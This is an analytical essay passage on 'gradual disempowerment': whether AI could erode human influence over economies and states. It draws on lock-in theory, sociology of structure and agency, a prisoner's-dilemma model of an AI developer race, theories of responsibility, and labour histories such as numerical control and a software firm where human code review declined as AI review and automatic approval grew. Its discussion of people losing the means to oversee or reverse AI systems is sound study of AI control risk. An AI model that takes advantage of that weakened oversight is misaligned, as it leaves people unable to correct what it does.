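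Leading models have replaced one another quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best language model when it appeared in March 2023. A year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and in early 2025 xAI's Grok 3 and then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from half to a quarter in about two years.

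The market for AI models is very unlike the one Arthur modelled, in which nothing can overtake a technology once its lead is large enough. His adopters never switch, but a company can often send the same request to a different AI model the next day. The number of other users also matters less than it does for a social network, which people join because their friends are there. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook's victory over Myspace as an example of lock-in. An AI model that summarises contracts is about as useful to a law firm whatever model other firms use.

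Switching models still takes work. Companies write instructions and tests to suit the way one model behaves, and have to check everything again if they change. In the same survey by Menlo Ventures, only 11 per cent of respondents had changed supplier in the previous year, while about two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the supplier they already had. OpenAI lost so much of its share partly because the market was growing fast and new business went to other suppliers.

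Jedlička suggests that early decisions about training data and about how models should behave leave "foundational imprints" on later models. This kind of path dependence might persist even after a change of supplier. The spread of Bing Chat's Sydney persona into another company's model is a small example. He does not measure how strong these imprints are, and developers can change a good deal in later training.

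Computing capacity changes hands much more slowly than models do. Jedlička writes that a few large technology companies control leading AI research. This is a little too simple, because his list omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but developers without their own data centres have to rent capacity. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft dominated the British cloud computing market and that customers rarely changed supplier, partly because of technical differences and charges for moving data out.

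Programmers have also written AI software for Nvidia's chips for many years, which gives the next programmer a reason to do the same. This resembles the rising payoff in Arthur's model, but it does not bind everyone equally. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal to use up to a million of Google's chips. A hospital or a town council lacks that bargaining power. It could download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and no supplier could then withdraw it. But it would still need computers and skilled staff to run the model.

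Going back to human work is the most important of the three for gradual disempowerment, and how often companies switch models is almost no evidence of whether they could do it. A company could change its model every six months and still lose every employee who knew how to do the job without one.

The Swedish payments company Klarna partly returned to human customer-service agents after shifting work to AI. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that the company had cut costs at the expense of quality, and it began recruiting people again. That was fairly easy because new agents don't need years of training and plenty of people could do the job.

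In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting precancerous growths. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it afterwards. The doctors, who had trained for years, may have come to rely on the tool within a few months. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients could explain some of the drop. The researchers also did not test whether the doctors would recover their skill with practice.

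### Costly reversal and irreversible loss

Three outcomes are easy to confuse. In inefficient lock-in, people are stuck with a technology that serves them worse than another would have. In costly reversal, they could abandon the technology, but doing so would take money, time or effort. In irreversible loss, nobody who wants to abandon it has the means to do so.

Gradual disempowerment does not require inefficient lock-in. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people may grow richer as they lose influence, and AI might do every job better than the person it replaced. Each step could pass a cost-benefit test of the kind Liebowitz and Margolis use, because one employer's decision to automate has little effect on anyone's political influence, and the employer has no reason to count that effect.

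The hypothesis requires reversal to be costly, since people who could cheaply take the work back would have little to fear. But historical examples of lock-in show only that reversal is costly. Spain, for example, could convert its railways if it thought the result was worth $5 billion. *The economics of path-dependence in industrial organization* (Antonelli, 1997) defines path dependence as a process that people's actions can always modify, though only to a limited extent.

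Lost knowledge can often be recovered too. In the 2000s the US government needed to make more of a material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, and found that it no longer knew how. It had kept few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left. It recovered the process after years of work and spending tens of millions of dollars.

Kulveit and colleagues need more than that, because, as Jedlička notes, they describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent". They add that people lose the means to reverse the change as reversal becomes harder. The British government that nationalised the coal wagons answered to voters and did not depend on the wagon owners' taxes. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies, and used their systems to collect it, would be much less able to take work away from them. The history of railways and reactors can't show whether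 this would happen, because in those cases a government outside the industry kept the power to change it.

The lock-in would also have to be global. If one large country kept its doctors and officials in practice, others could relearn from them. Jedlička expects countries with different institutions to take different paths, which would make it more likely that at least one would do so. This safeguard would fail if countries that automated fully could force the others to follow or fall behind, but the permanence would then come from competition between states, not from lock-in.

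## Whether outcomes nobody chose count as lost control

Long before computers, people produced results that none of them had chosen. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson observed in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In Ferguson's example, the first man to follow a leader wanted some immediate advantage and did not see that he was setting a precedent for permanent subordination, which greedy men would later use to seize his property.

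Ferguson went too far when he added that "no constitution is formed by concert". Twenty years later, delegates in Philadelphia together wrote one for the United States. He could have replied that they borrowed heavily from British and colonial practice, and that they did not foresee the political parties that soon dominated the system they designed.

In an 1890 letter, *Engels to J. Bloch*, Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels compared history to forces in mechanics. If one person pulls a cart north and another pulls it equally hard to the east, it moves north-east, where neither wanted it to go. Engels thought each person's will is similarly obstructed by everyone else's, so that "what emerges is something that no one willed". But he warned Bloch not to conclude that individual wills count for nothing; the cart would have moved differently if either person hadn't pulled.

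Engels's comparison does not support his further belief that economic forces prevail in the end, because pulls in arbitrary directions can add up to movement in any direction. He needed a separate reason to think that most people pull the same way, such as Dafoe's argument that competition eliminates or converts the groups that don't.

### Structure and agency

Sociologists discuss this problem in terms of structure and agency. Structure means the lasting arrangements people live within, such as laws, markets and job roles. Agency is people's capacity to act, and to act differently.

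In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens argued that structure exists only in what people do and in the memories that guide them. Someone who speaks English correctly means to be understood, but also unintentionally helps to keep the language going. English would cease to exist if everybody stopped speaking, writing and remembering it.

Giddens illustrates unintended results with two kinds of coin scattered at random on a chessboard. Each coin is moved until at least half of its neighbours are its own kind. The coins stand for residents who feel no hostility towards the other group but don't want to be in a local minority. The board ends up extremely segregated, a result Giddens describes as "everyone's doing and no one's".

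He also insists that people who "have no choice" are still acting. A manager who cuts staff because a rival did so has a reason and could explain it, whereas a person who blinks when something moves near the eye is only reacting.

The British sociologist Margaret Archer (1995) challenged Giddens's theory. According to *The social world as morphogenesis* (2012), she disagreed most with his claim that structure and agency cannot be separated even in thought. In her account, structure comes first and conditions what people do, and their actions then reproduce or change it for those who come later. A country's age structure is a simple example. A government that wants more thirty-year-old workers has to rely on people born in the country thirty years ago or attract workers from abroad.

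Robert Archer (1999), in *Structure, Agency and the Sociology of Education*, defended her side with the case of an English junior school that local authority advisers had criticised in a report. The head and deputy had half an hour to read the report before the school's governors saw it, and they could correct its facts but not its judgements. They were free to walk out, but doing so would have damaged their careers. Archer argues that this penalty was part of the relationship between the school and the authority, and would have remained if other teachers had replaced them. He writes that structure works "through people, not in spite of people".

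Stones argues in *Refusing the realism-structuration divide* that realism and structuration theory are compatible. The two still lead to different versions of the complaint that a theory leaves out human choice. If a writer says that competition forces firms to automate, a critic who follows Giddens can ask what managers do, week by week, that keeps the competition going. A writer who can't answer has reified competition, a mistake that Giddens thinks social scientists make too.

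By Margaret Archer's reasoning, a critic who says nobody chose an outcome has to specify which people did not choose it, and when. An official who joins a fully automated tax office in 2040 will not have chosen to automate it, though officials in 2030 may have. Someone explaining what happens in 2040 can take the automated office as given and still accept that people built it.

Giddens's view is reassuring in that people could in principle undo any structure if they stopped acting it out. It is less reassuring if AI systems come to do most of the buying, hiring and record-keeping, because people can't end a practice by stopping if they no longer take part in it.

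### A race between two developers

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each decide whether to be cautious or to race. The table shows how much each developer values each possible result, with A's value first.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing therefore gets A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

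Each developer fully controls its own act and can prevent the outcome in which both are cautious, but neither can bring that outcome about alone. This explanation consists entirely of the two developers' choices and their reasons for them.

An enforceable agreement would change the result. If the developers sign a contract under which anyone who races loses 2 points, a developer who races scores 2 instead of 4 against a cautious rival, and 0 instead of 2 against one who also races. Caution then scores higher in both cases, so both developers choose it and neither is penalized. Any penalty above 1 would work if the developers caught every breach. If they caught only one in four, the penalty would have to be above 4.

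The two developers might both stay cautious without an enforcer if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each is cautious until the other races, then races in every later round, and that after each round the probability of another is *d*. Permanent caution is worth 3/(1 − *d*) on average. Racing immediately is worth 4 now and 2 in each later round, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*) on average. Caution is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. But each developer must be able to see what the other did, and the arrangement fails if winning one race ends the contest, because the loser then has no later round to retaliate in.

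The payoffs are assumptions, and small changes to them can alter the result. If racing ahead of a cautious rival were worth only 2.5, perhaps because a rushed product would damage the company's reputation, neither developer would want to race against a cautious rival. To both be cautious, they would need only some assurance about each other's plans.

The table also leaves out everyone except the two developers. A contract would give them control over whether they race, but they could use a similar contract to keep prices high, so whether a contract helps the public depends on who writes its terms.

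### Three accounts of control

If the developers never had an agreement, it is not obvious what control of the race they have lost. *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, an extract from Giddens's book, defines control as the capability of influencing the circumstances in which other people act. This definition fits a manager's control over a worker, but it is little help in deciding whether a whole society controls its climate or its economy.

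Control can be defined in at least three other ways. On an intention account, people control an outcome if they meant to bring it about. On a responsiveness account, they control it if it would have been different had they wanted something different. On a reversal account, they control it if they can undo it. The accounts conflict in some familiar cases.

| Outcome | Did people intend it? | Does it respond to what they want? | Can they reverse it? |
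|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jams in a city | No | Yes, if voters accept the cost | Yes, within months |
| Britain's currency crisis of 1992 | Only some speculators did | More to investors than to voters | Not at the old exchange rate |
| Climate change | No | Slowly and partly | Mostly not, though they can limit further warming |
| An economy run largely by AI | Possibly | It depends on how the systems work and whom they serve | It depends on what skills and powers people keep |

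Traffic jams are the easiest case of an outcome that nobody intends but people can still notice and correct. In a seven-month trial in 2006, Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. It rose again when the trial ended. The city's residents then voted to bring the charge back, and it stayed in place.

People can lose control of one outcome and gain control of another in the same event. In September 1992, investors sold pounds faster than the Bank of England could buy them. Some, such as George Soros, were betting on a fall, while others only wanted to protect their money from one. The government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 per cent and announced a further rise to 15, then gave up the same evening and left the European exchange-rate system. It had clearly lost control of the exchange rate, but it could now set interest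 rates to suit the British economy, and by January it had cut them to 6 per cent.

Climate change resembles the race between the two developers, but it involves nearly two hundred governments. No government controls the global temperature, though each more or less controls its own emissions. Reversibility is a poor test of control here, because most of the warming so far will last for centuries even if emissions stop. Governments still have a good deal of control over how much more warming there will be.

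Reversibility is also too strict as a general test of control. Doctors eradicated smallpox deliberately and under close supervision, and nobody thinks the campaign was out of control just because they meant the result to be permanent.

Intention may be the most misleading of the three when applied to AI. A country could vote to automate its whole economy, knowing what this involved, and then be unable to reverse the decision. Its citizens would have intended the result but would still have given up control over what came next.

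Responsiveness has a different weakness, which is that people can get what they want without being able to ensure that they keep getting it. Suppose AI systems supplied whatever people asked for because developers had trained them well, but people had no way to make them continue. They would be in a similar position to a small child whose meals depend a great deal on what the child likes, but whose parents could stop cooking them.

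A better standard is collective control, a group's ability to notice an outcome it does not want and change it by its own means. Under this standard, outcomes should still follow what people want, but people must also have the means to change them. Stockholm's voters had collective control over their traffic. The two developers lack it over their race until they can enforce an agreement. People in the well-behaved AI economy also lack it, although they might live very comfortably.

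### Was anyone ever in control?

A sceptic could object to the AI arguments that AI can't take away control over prices and states if no one ever had it. Nobody sets the price of bread in a market economy, and states grew out of wars, marriages and taxes that no one coordinated, as Ferguson saw.

This objection defeats any version of the argument in which control means intention, but it misses another kind of control, which bread prices also illustrate. If shoppers come to prefer rye, bakers who notice will bake more of it, although nobody decided how much rye bread the country should eat. Shoppers can get what they want by spending their money at another bakery, and they could lose that ability even though none of them ever set a price.

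In Ireland in the 1840s, potato blight destroyed the crop on which labourers lived, and most had little money to buy other food. Farmers and merchants went on exporting grain and cattle to buyers who could pay. By 1847 Ireland was importing more grain than it exported, but many people still could not afford it, and about a million died. Markets respond to money, so people without an income have very little influence on what a market supplies.

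The objection does expose an exaggeration. "Humanity will lose control of its future" suggests that humanity once had such control and shared it fairly evenly. In 1800 very few people anywhere could vote, and millions were enslaved. A claim about lost control therefore needs to specify who had influence, over what, and when.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions nobody directed served people at all because those institutions could not run without people. Giddens's idea of the "dialectic of control" lends this some support. In his account, every form of dependence gives subordinates some resources for influencing their superiors, though how much use they can make of these resources varies greatly from one setting to another.

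History supports only a qualified version of this explanation. After the Black Death of 1348–49 killed perhaps half of England's population, labourers were scarce, and their wages eventually rose despite a 1351 law meant to hold them down. But in much of eastern Europe, landlords who were short of workers tied peasants to the land. American plantation owners depended on enslaved workers for almost everything and used violence to keep them. Being needed gives people influence if they can refuse to work, and employers who badly need workers have a reason to stop them from refusing.

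Institutions also serve some people they don't need, such as pensioners who will never work again. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote, and that workers support pensions because they expect to grow old. That is plausible, but it means laws and elections protect people who have no labour to withhold. Those protections might last for a while after labour is no longer generally needed. We can't tell from history how long, because every society so far has needed most of its adults to work.

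The sceptic is right that nobody directed the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues can still be right that people could lose influence over it. How much they would lose depends on how much of that influence came from being needed, which nobody has measured. Giddens writes that someone who can no longer make any difference to a course of events has ceased to be an agent in it. This describes the fear better than "losing control" does, since most people never controlled the economy.

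### Responsibility without a culprit

If nobody chose an outcome, people may conclude that nobody has to answer for it. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger argues that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and that calling a disaster an accident absolves developers who should have known better. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, commented that "structural" sounds to him more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without the word, people would think developers only needed to be more careful and would overlook the incentives to be careless.

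The law recognises several ways that people can be to blame for harm they did not want. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists oblique intent, when someone knows that harm will follow as a side effect; recklessness, when they know it might; and negligence, when they should have known. A developer that races despite knowing that a catastrophe is possible could be reckless even if its rival would have done the same.

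But many people contribute to a bad outcome without doing anything reckless. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) discussed such people in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, using the clothing industry as her example. She cites research on the American retailer J.C. Penney, which bought clothes through an American importer. The importer used an exporter in the Philippines, which hired a local contractor, which used smaller factories and people sewing at home. The workers at the end of such chains often got less than 6 per cent of the retail price.

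A factory owner in this chain can say, often truthfully, that he would go out of business if he paid more. Governments of poor countries can say that they will lose the factories if they enforce their labour laws. Young accepts that these pressures are real. She still blames owners who break the law and managers who hire thugs to beat union organisers. Blame of this kind fits what she calls the liability model of responsibility, in which a particular person is responsible for a particular harm because they knowingly and voluntarily caused it.

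Young adds a second model, based on social connection, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it, including shoppers who have done nothing unusual. Punishing one offender does not remove the others' responsibility. This responsibility is mainly for the future, because the process is continuing and nobody can trace how much harm each person caused. It also covers conditions that people normally take for granted, such as retailers' habit of devoting more attention and money to advertising than to the workers' pay. People with more power to change the process have more responsibility.

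Young thinks people can meet this responsibility only by acting together, because no single shopper or factory can change the industry. One of her examples is a legal minimum for wages and conditions, which protects decent employers from rivals who would undercut them. It serves the same purpose as the penalty in the developers' contract.

In the AI race, the liability model would apply to a developer that lied about its safety tests, and the social connection model would apply to the race as a whole. Under the second model, chief executives, investors and legislators would have the most responsibility for changing the conditions that reward racing, and an office worker who uses a chatbot would have a little. A chief executive could not excuse himself by saying that a rival would have raced anyway, because he would still be responsible for trying to change that.

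This answers much of Shah's worry, but it has drawbacks. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model leads people to play down collective guilt, such as that of the American public for re-electing George W. Bush during the Iraq war. Young also admits that most people take part in far more unjust processes than they could work to change, and she leaves how to choose among them for later work.

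She holds that victims share the responsibility. Sweatshop workers have the strongest interest in better conditions and know the most about them, although they often need outside help to organise safely. Workers replaced by AI would have the same interest, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, they would have much less power to act on it. They could do more before they were replaced, while employers and governments still needed them.

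## What labour histories of automation show about who decides

The AI arguments mostly treat automation as a response to pressure on employers to cut costs. Labour historians have found that employers also automate to gain control over workers. *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (Braverman, 1974) is the best-known account of this motive.

Harry Braverman, who trained as a coppersmith before going into publishing, started from a problem every employer has. Hiring someone for a day buys eight hours of that person's time, but not a fixed amount of work. Skilled workers can influence how much they do because they know how long a job takes and the manager often doesn't.

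Braverman saw Frederick Taylor's scientific management as an attempt to solve this problem. Managers study a job and collect what the workers know about it. They move the planning into an office and give each worker detailed instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. It also saves money, because a firm that splits a craft into simple tasks can pay low wages for most of them. He expected managers to do the same to clerks and other office workers.

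Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) mentions a common charge that Braverman was nostalgic for craft work, which he had already answered in his book's introduction. A more serious objection is that managers may want control without getting it. The American historian David Noble made this criticism of Braverman's remarks on machine tools, a subject Noble studied for years.

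### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to shape. In the 1940s a machinist guided it with levers and cranks and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch. Most machine tools made small batches of many different parts, so building an automatic machine for each part made no sense. Engineers needed to build a machine that could follow a tape, and to solve the much harder problem of putting instructions on the tape.

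*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984) describes two solutions. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and the machine repeated them when the tape was played back. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated a version in 1947 that was accurate to a thousandth of an inch. Kurt Vonnegut, then a GE publicist, used record-playback in his novel *Player Piano*.

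In numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the part, then a path for the cutting tool, and finally hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, so a machinist did not need to make the first part. John Parsons, whose company in Michigan made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. He hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop it, and the laboratory demonstrated a milling machine in 1952.

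Industry was not very interested in numerical control. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, reports that by 1953 only one machine-tool builder had put its own money into it. The Air Force then created a market. It had been planning to stockpile conventional machine tools for a future war, but in 1955 it switched much of the order to numerical control. It paid for 105 machines, put them in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn how to use them. Between 1949 and 1959 it spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology.

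The Air Force also influenced the software. It wanted a programming language that could direct a cutting tool along five axes at once, and MIT developed one called APT, which needed a large computer and highly trained programmers. Several aircraft companies already had simpler languages that suited their own work, but senior managers made their staff switch to APT because the companies' Air Force contracts covered their costs and added a profit. Small workshops had no such contracts, and most could not afford APT.

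### Why General Electric dropped record-playback

GE had some ordinary commercial reasons to give up on record-playback. Its system contained about two hundred electronic tubes, which frightened factory managers, and small errors in the recording could grow when the machine played it back. GE also sold its controls only to machine-tool builders, who did not want to make their existing designs obsolete. Harry Palmer, Holmes's superior, thought the factories using machine tools would have wanted the system but never heard about it.

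Labour relations mattered too. In early 1946 a strike closed GE's plants across the country, and the company had to grant a raise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. Holmes started his project later that year. He recalled that the engineers did not tell the union about it.

An engineer from a machine-tool company who saw record-playback complained that he wanted a machine to "do what I say, not what I do." Noble thinks this meant both that record-playback could only repeat what a machinist was able to do and that it left the machinist, not the manager, in charge of how the machine did it. Earl Troup, a GE applications engineer, said that numerical control moved this power to management, and asked "why shouldn't we have control over it?" GE stopped promoting record-playback once it had accepted a multimillion-dollar order for numerical control equipment.

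Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for the Air Force, disagreed with the choice. He argued in 1951 that recording would be much cheaper for most machine tools, and accused MIT of failing to compare the two methods objectively. MIT's engineers were also building a digital computer and wanted to find uses for it. One of them, William Pease, was a vice-president of a company that advertised numerical controls.

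Identifiable people with interests therefore made a choice that looked like technical necessity. This conclusion depends on three facts: record-playback worked well enough for much ordinary machining, people with money and authority knew about it, and they rejected it for reasons that were not only technical. Noble has good evidence for all three, although many of the remarks about control come from interviews some thirty years later, and he wrote the book as a contribution to the labour movement. He does not show that record-playback would have turned out better, and nobody can know, because nobody gave it comparable funding.

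The case also counts against Ellul's view that engineers measure two methods and adopt the better one. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods fairly, either before or after one was adopted. Noble found that firms rarely checked whether a new machine had earned back its cost, because a manager who had argued for buying it had little desire to document a mistake.

### What happened on the shop floor

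Managers hoped that numerical control would let them hire less skilled operators and end pacing, machinists' old practice of holding output below what the machines could do. Machinists had many reasons for pacing, such as fear that finishing a job too quickly would lead managers to cut the rate for it.

The machines disappointed the managers. Drills wandered, cutters wore down, and castings bent when clamped and sprang back when released, so somebody had to notice these problems and correct them. One operator said that "all you can do automatically on them is produce scrap." Many firms put unskilled people on the new machines, regretted it, and soon raised the grade of the job.

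Because operators had to be able to correct the machine, they could also slow it down. Noble found that the speed dials in many workshops were set at 70 or 80 per cent of the speed the programmer had intended. Some managers responded by writing programs for 130 per cent. Others locked the dials, and then could not get usable parts.

A GE plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, both had newer machines with small computers attached, on which an operator could edit the program. Managers at Lynn did not let operators do this, but operators at Kongsberg routinely changed the order of cuts or rewrote whole programs, and a programmer there told Noble that the operator knew best. The Norwegian metalworkers' union had hired its own computer researchers in 1971, and the Kongsberg branch had a "data shop steward" who examined every new system before management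 introduced it.

Similar machines could therefore be used with very different divisions of authority. Two managers in Connecticut first told Noble that operators could not understand programming. When he pointed out that operators already read the tapes to spot mistakes, one of the managers admitted that management did not want them to program.

### Aircraft parts, consent and competition

The first objection to this history is that numerical control was better for the parts the Air Force needed. Noble concedes this for the most complex parts, which had to be cut along four or five axes and which no machinist could have made by hand. The Air Force's requirements made some form of numerical control nearly necessary. But Noble estimates that machinists could do more than 90 per cent of metalworking, and the Air Force's needs do not explain why no one offered record-playback to small workshops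 making simple parts.

B. Kuttner, who ran a tool company in Michigan, disagreed about the small workshops. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, he said that they owned about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines, used them for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and left an experienced machinist in charge of the planning and the cutting. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of these machines. But those larger plants also had 60 per cent of all machine tools, so by then smaller plants had a proportionate share of the numerically controlled ones.

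Kuttner's experience is evidence against the idea that numerical control always takes skill away from workers. It fits the Kongsberg case, where the people in charge also decided to let machinists do the programming. We can infer little from it about the 1950s, when the machines cost far more. Hamilton (1997) describes four British projects from that decade to build automatic controls for machine tools. The companies abandoned all four because the expected market failed to appear. This suggests that the Air Force's money mattered a great deal, though British industry differed from American industry in other ways.

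Another objection is that Braverman and his followers portrayed managers as too powerful and workers as too passive. In the 1970s the sociologist Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in a factory where another sociologist, Donald Roy, had worked thirty years earlier. Burawoy's *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) describes how operators treated the piece rates as a game they called "making out". They tried to produce enough to earn a good bonus, but not so much that managers would cut the rate. The game made the day pass faster and kept the operators producing parts with little open coercion. By playing it, they accepted most of the rules.

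This is a good correction to Braverman, and the dials set at 70 per cent that Noble describes support it. Workers had real influence over how fast they worked and what they earned, but other people chose the machines. A machinist could bargain successfully over the rate for a numerically controlled lathe without having any say in the decision to buy it.

The objection that matters most for AI is that competition may push all managers towards the same choice. Numerical control spread around the world, and as computers became cheaper it might have displaced record-playback whatever GE had done in 1947.

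Competition cannot explain the original choice, however, because the aircraft companies were spending the Air Force's money and had little reason to keep costs down. Record-playback also remained the usual way to program industrial robots into the 1980s, with a worker guiding the arm through a task once. Competition better explains the later spread of numerical control, but the firms that adopted it still differed over who wrote the programs. Kongsberg is weak evidence of how long such differences can last, because it was a state-owned weapons factory with some shelter from competitors.

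### Screenwriters and programmers

Hollywood's screenwriters had a say in how studios could use AI before studios relied on it much. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, went on strike for 148 days from May 2023, partly over AI. According to Michigan Public (2023), 99 per cent of the members who voted approved the resulting contract. It let writers use AI if the company agreed, but the company could not require them to, and it had to tell them if any material it gave them came from AI. Companies also could not treat AI-generated text as source material, which would have let them pay a writer less for adapting it.

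That contract expired on 1 May 2026, this time without a strike. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides reached a deal within weeks. The new contract runs for four years instead of the usual three, and members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. About half as many members voted as in 2023. Particle.news' *Writers Guild Ratifies Four-Year Deal With Studios* says the AI rules largely repeat the earlier ones. The main addition seems to concern training. Studios that license scripts to AI developers have to meet the union and bargain over payment, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, a report on a similar deal for directors.

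The actors' union got a stricter rule on replacement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor. Union leaders expect this to keep such performers rare, but a producer and an actor could easily disagree about what counts as significant.

These contracts are good evidence that organised workers can set some of the terms on which employers use AI, though a duty to bargain about training does not oblige the studios to pay anything. GE's machinists also had a strong union, but the company had not told them there was anything to bargain about. The writers won largely because studios could not make new scripted shows without them, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that influence comes from being needed.

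Most workers have no such contract. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company emailed his research and development staff, telling them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He measured productivity by the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

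The company reached the target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests each, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Output hardly changed when the officer sent the email. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began using AI, and kept rising with use. The researchers compared each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Since developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, the size of the effect is uncertain.

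The officer's email seems to have influenced what the developers decided. Many of them took up AI in the months after it, and the company paid for the tools without limit. Spending on the main tool rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer. As with the Air Force and numerical control, the people at the top set the goal and paid for the means, and everyone else decided how to respond.

Human review declined without anyone announcing a target for it. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, so roughly nine times as many changes went through without human review. The share that humans commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The researchers found no sudden fall in quality, since the company did not have to undo a larger share of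 changes, but they could not measure slower kinds of damage.

Some of this result was deliberate, although it looks like Winner's drift. Late in the study the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and someone must have authorised that. Braverman would also have been surprised that managers gained the most. Their output rose by about 86 per cent when they adopted AI, apparently because people who had mostly been planning work could now do some of it themselves.

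### Deciders who may lose influence later

Historians can use names, dates and budgets to show who decided to automate. The Air Force bought the machines, and GE stopped promoting the alternative. Claims that AI advances without anyone deciding deserve the same scrutiny. An investigator could ask the software company who approved automatic review and what they expected it to do.

Identifying who makes the decisions doesn't refute the claim that most people are losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues accept that firms and governments make them. Machinists at GE lost influence because of a decision, and knowing who made it would not have enabled them to reverse it. If anything, Noble's history suggests that the people who choose a technology may prefer the version that gives others less say.

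Labour histories also can't show whether the people who decide on AI today will keep their influence. A numerically controlled machine followed a program that someone at the company had written, and managers who disliked the result could change the program or unlock the dials. Machinists limited the managers' control far more than the machines did. At the software company, AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests by April 2026 and reviewing most of them. Its managers could order a return to full human review, but this would work only if enough of their engineers still understood the code. The company could test this by having engineers review a random sample of the automatically approved changes every few months, without help from AI, and recording how many serious faults they caught.

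## Feenberg's critical theory of technology against Ellul's pessimism

The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who studied under the social theorist Herbert Marcuse, thinks Ellul saw no solution because Ellul considered too few kinds of technology. In *Democratic Rationalization*, he accuses Ellul and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger of confusing technology in general with the particular technologies the West developed over the last century.

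In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to Japanese undergraduates, Feenberg (2003) sorts theories of technology by two questions. One is whether technology is neutral, serving any purpose equally well, or carries values of its own. The other is whether people can decide how it develops next.

| | Technology is autonomous | People can control technology |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
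| Technology carries values | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Instrumentalism is the everyday view that technology is a tool and its users choose the ends. Feenberg's example is the American saying "Guns don't kill people, people kill people."

Determinists in Feenberg's sense also think technology is neutral, but they believe people have to adapt to it. They are usually optimists, because they think it serves needs that everyone has. This definition is narrower than most, but the founders of Mechanize fit it well.

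Substantivists, including Heidegger and Ellul, think technology carries its own values and imposes them whatever its users intend. Feenberg explains this view, substantivism, by comparing money with religion. Money can pay for almost any way of life, while a religion commits its followers to one. Substantivists think technology is more like a religion, so a society that adopts it ends up devoted to efficiency and power, whatever it valued before.

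Feenberg calls his position critical theory. He agrees with the substantivists that technology carries values, but thinks people can choose which ones. Winner's idea of technology as a form of legislation is similar.

The table is less useful where people's control changes over time. On Hughes's account, a technical system could start in the right-hand column and move to the left, and on Kulveit and colleagues' account, a whole society could do the same.

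### From an open design to a technical code

A substantivist could say that if every technology serves efficiency and power, control is trivial, and choosing between designs matters about as much as choosing between soaps in a supermarket. Feenberg answers by explaining how designs get settled.

Feenberg starts from the constructivist finding that technical requirements do not fully determine design. Engineers usually have several workable solutions, and their idea of the problem may change while they are solving it, as happened with the bicycle.

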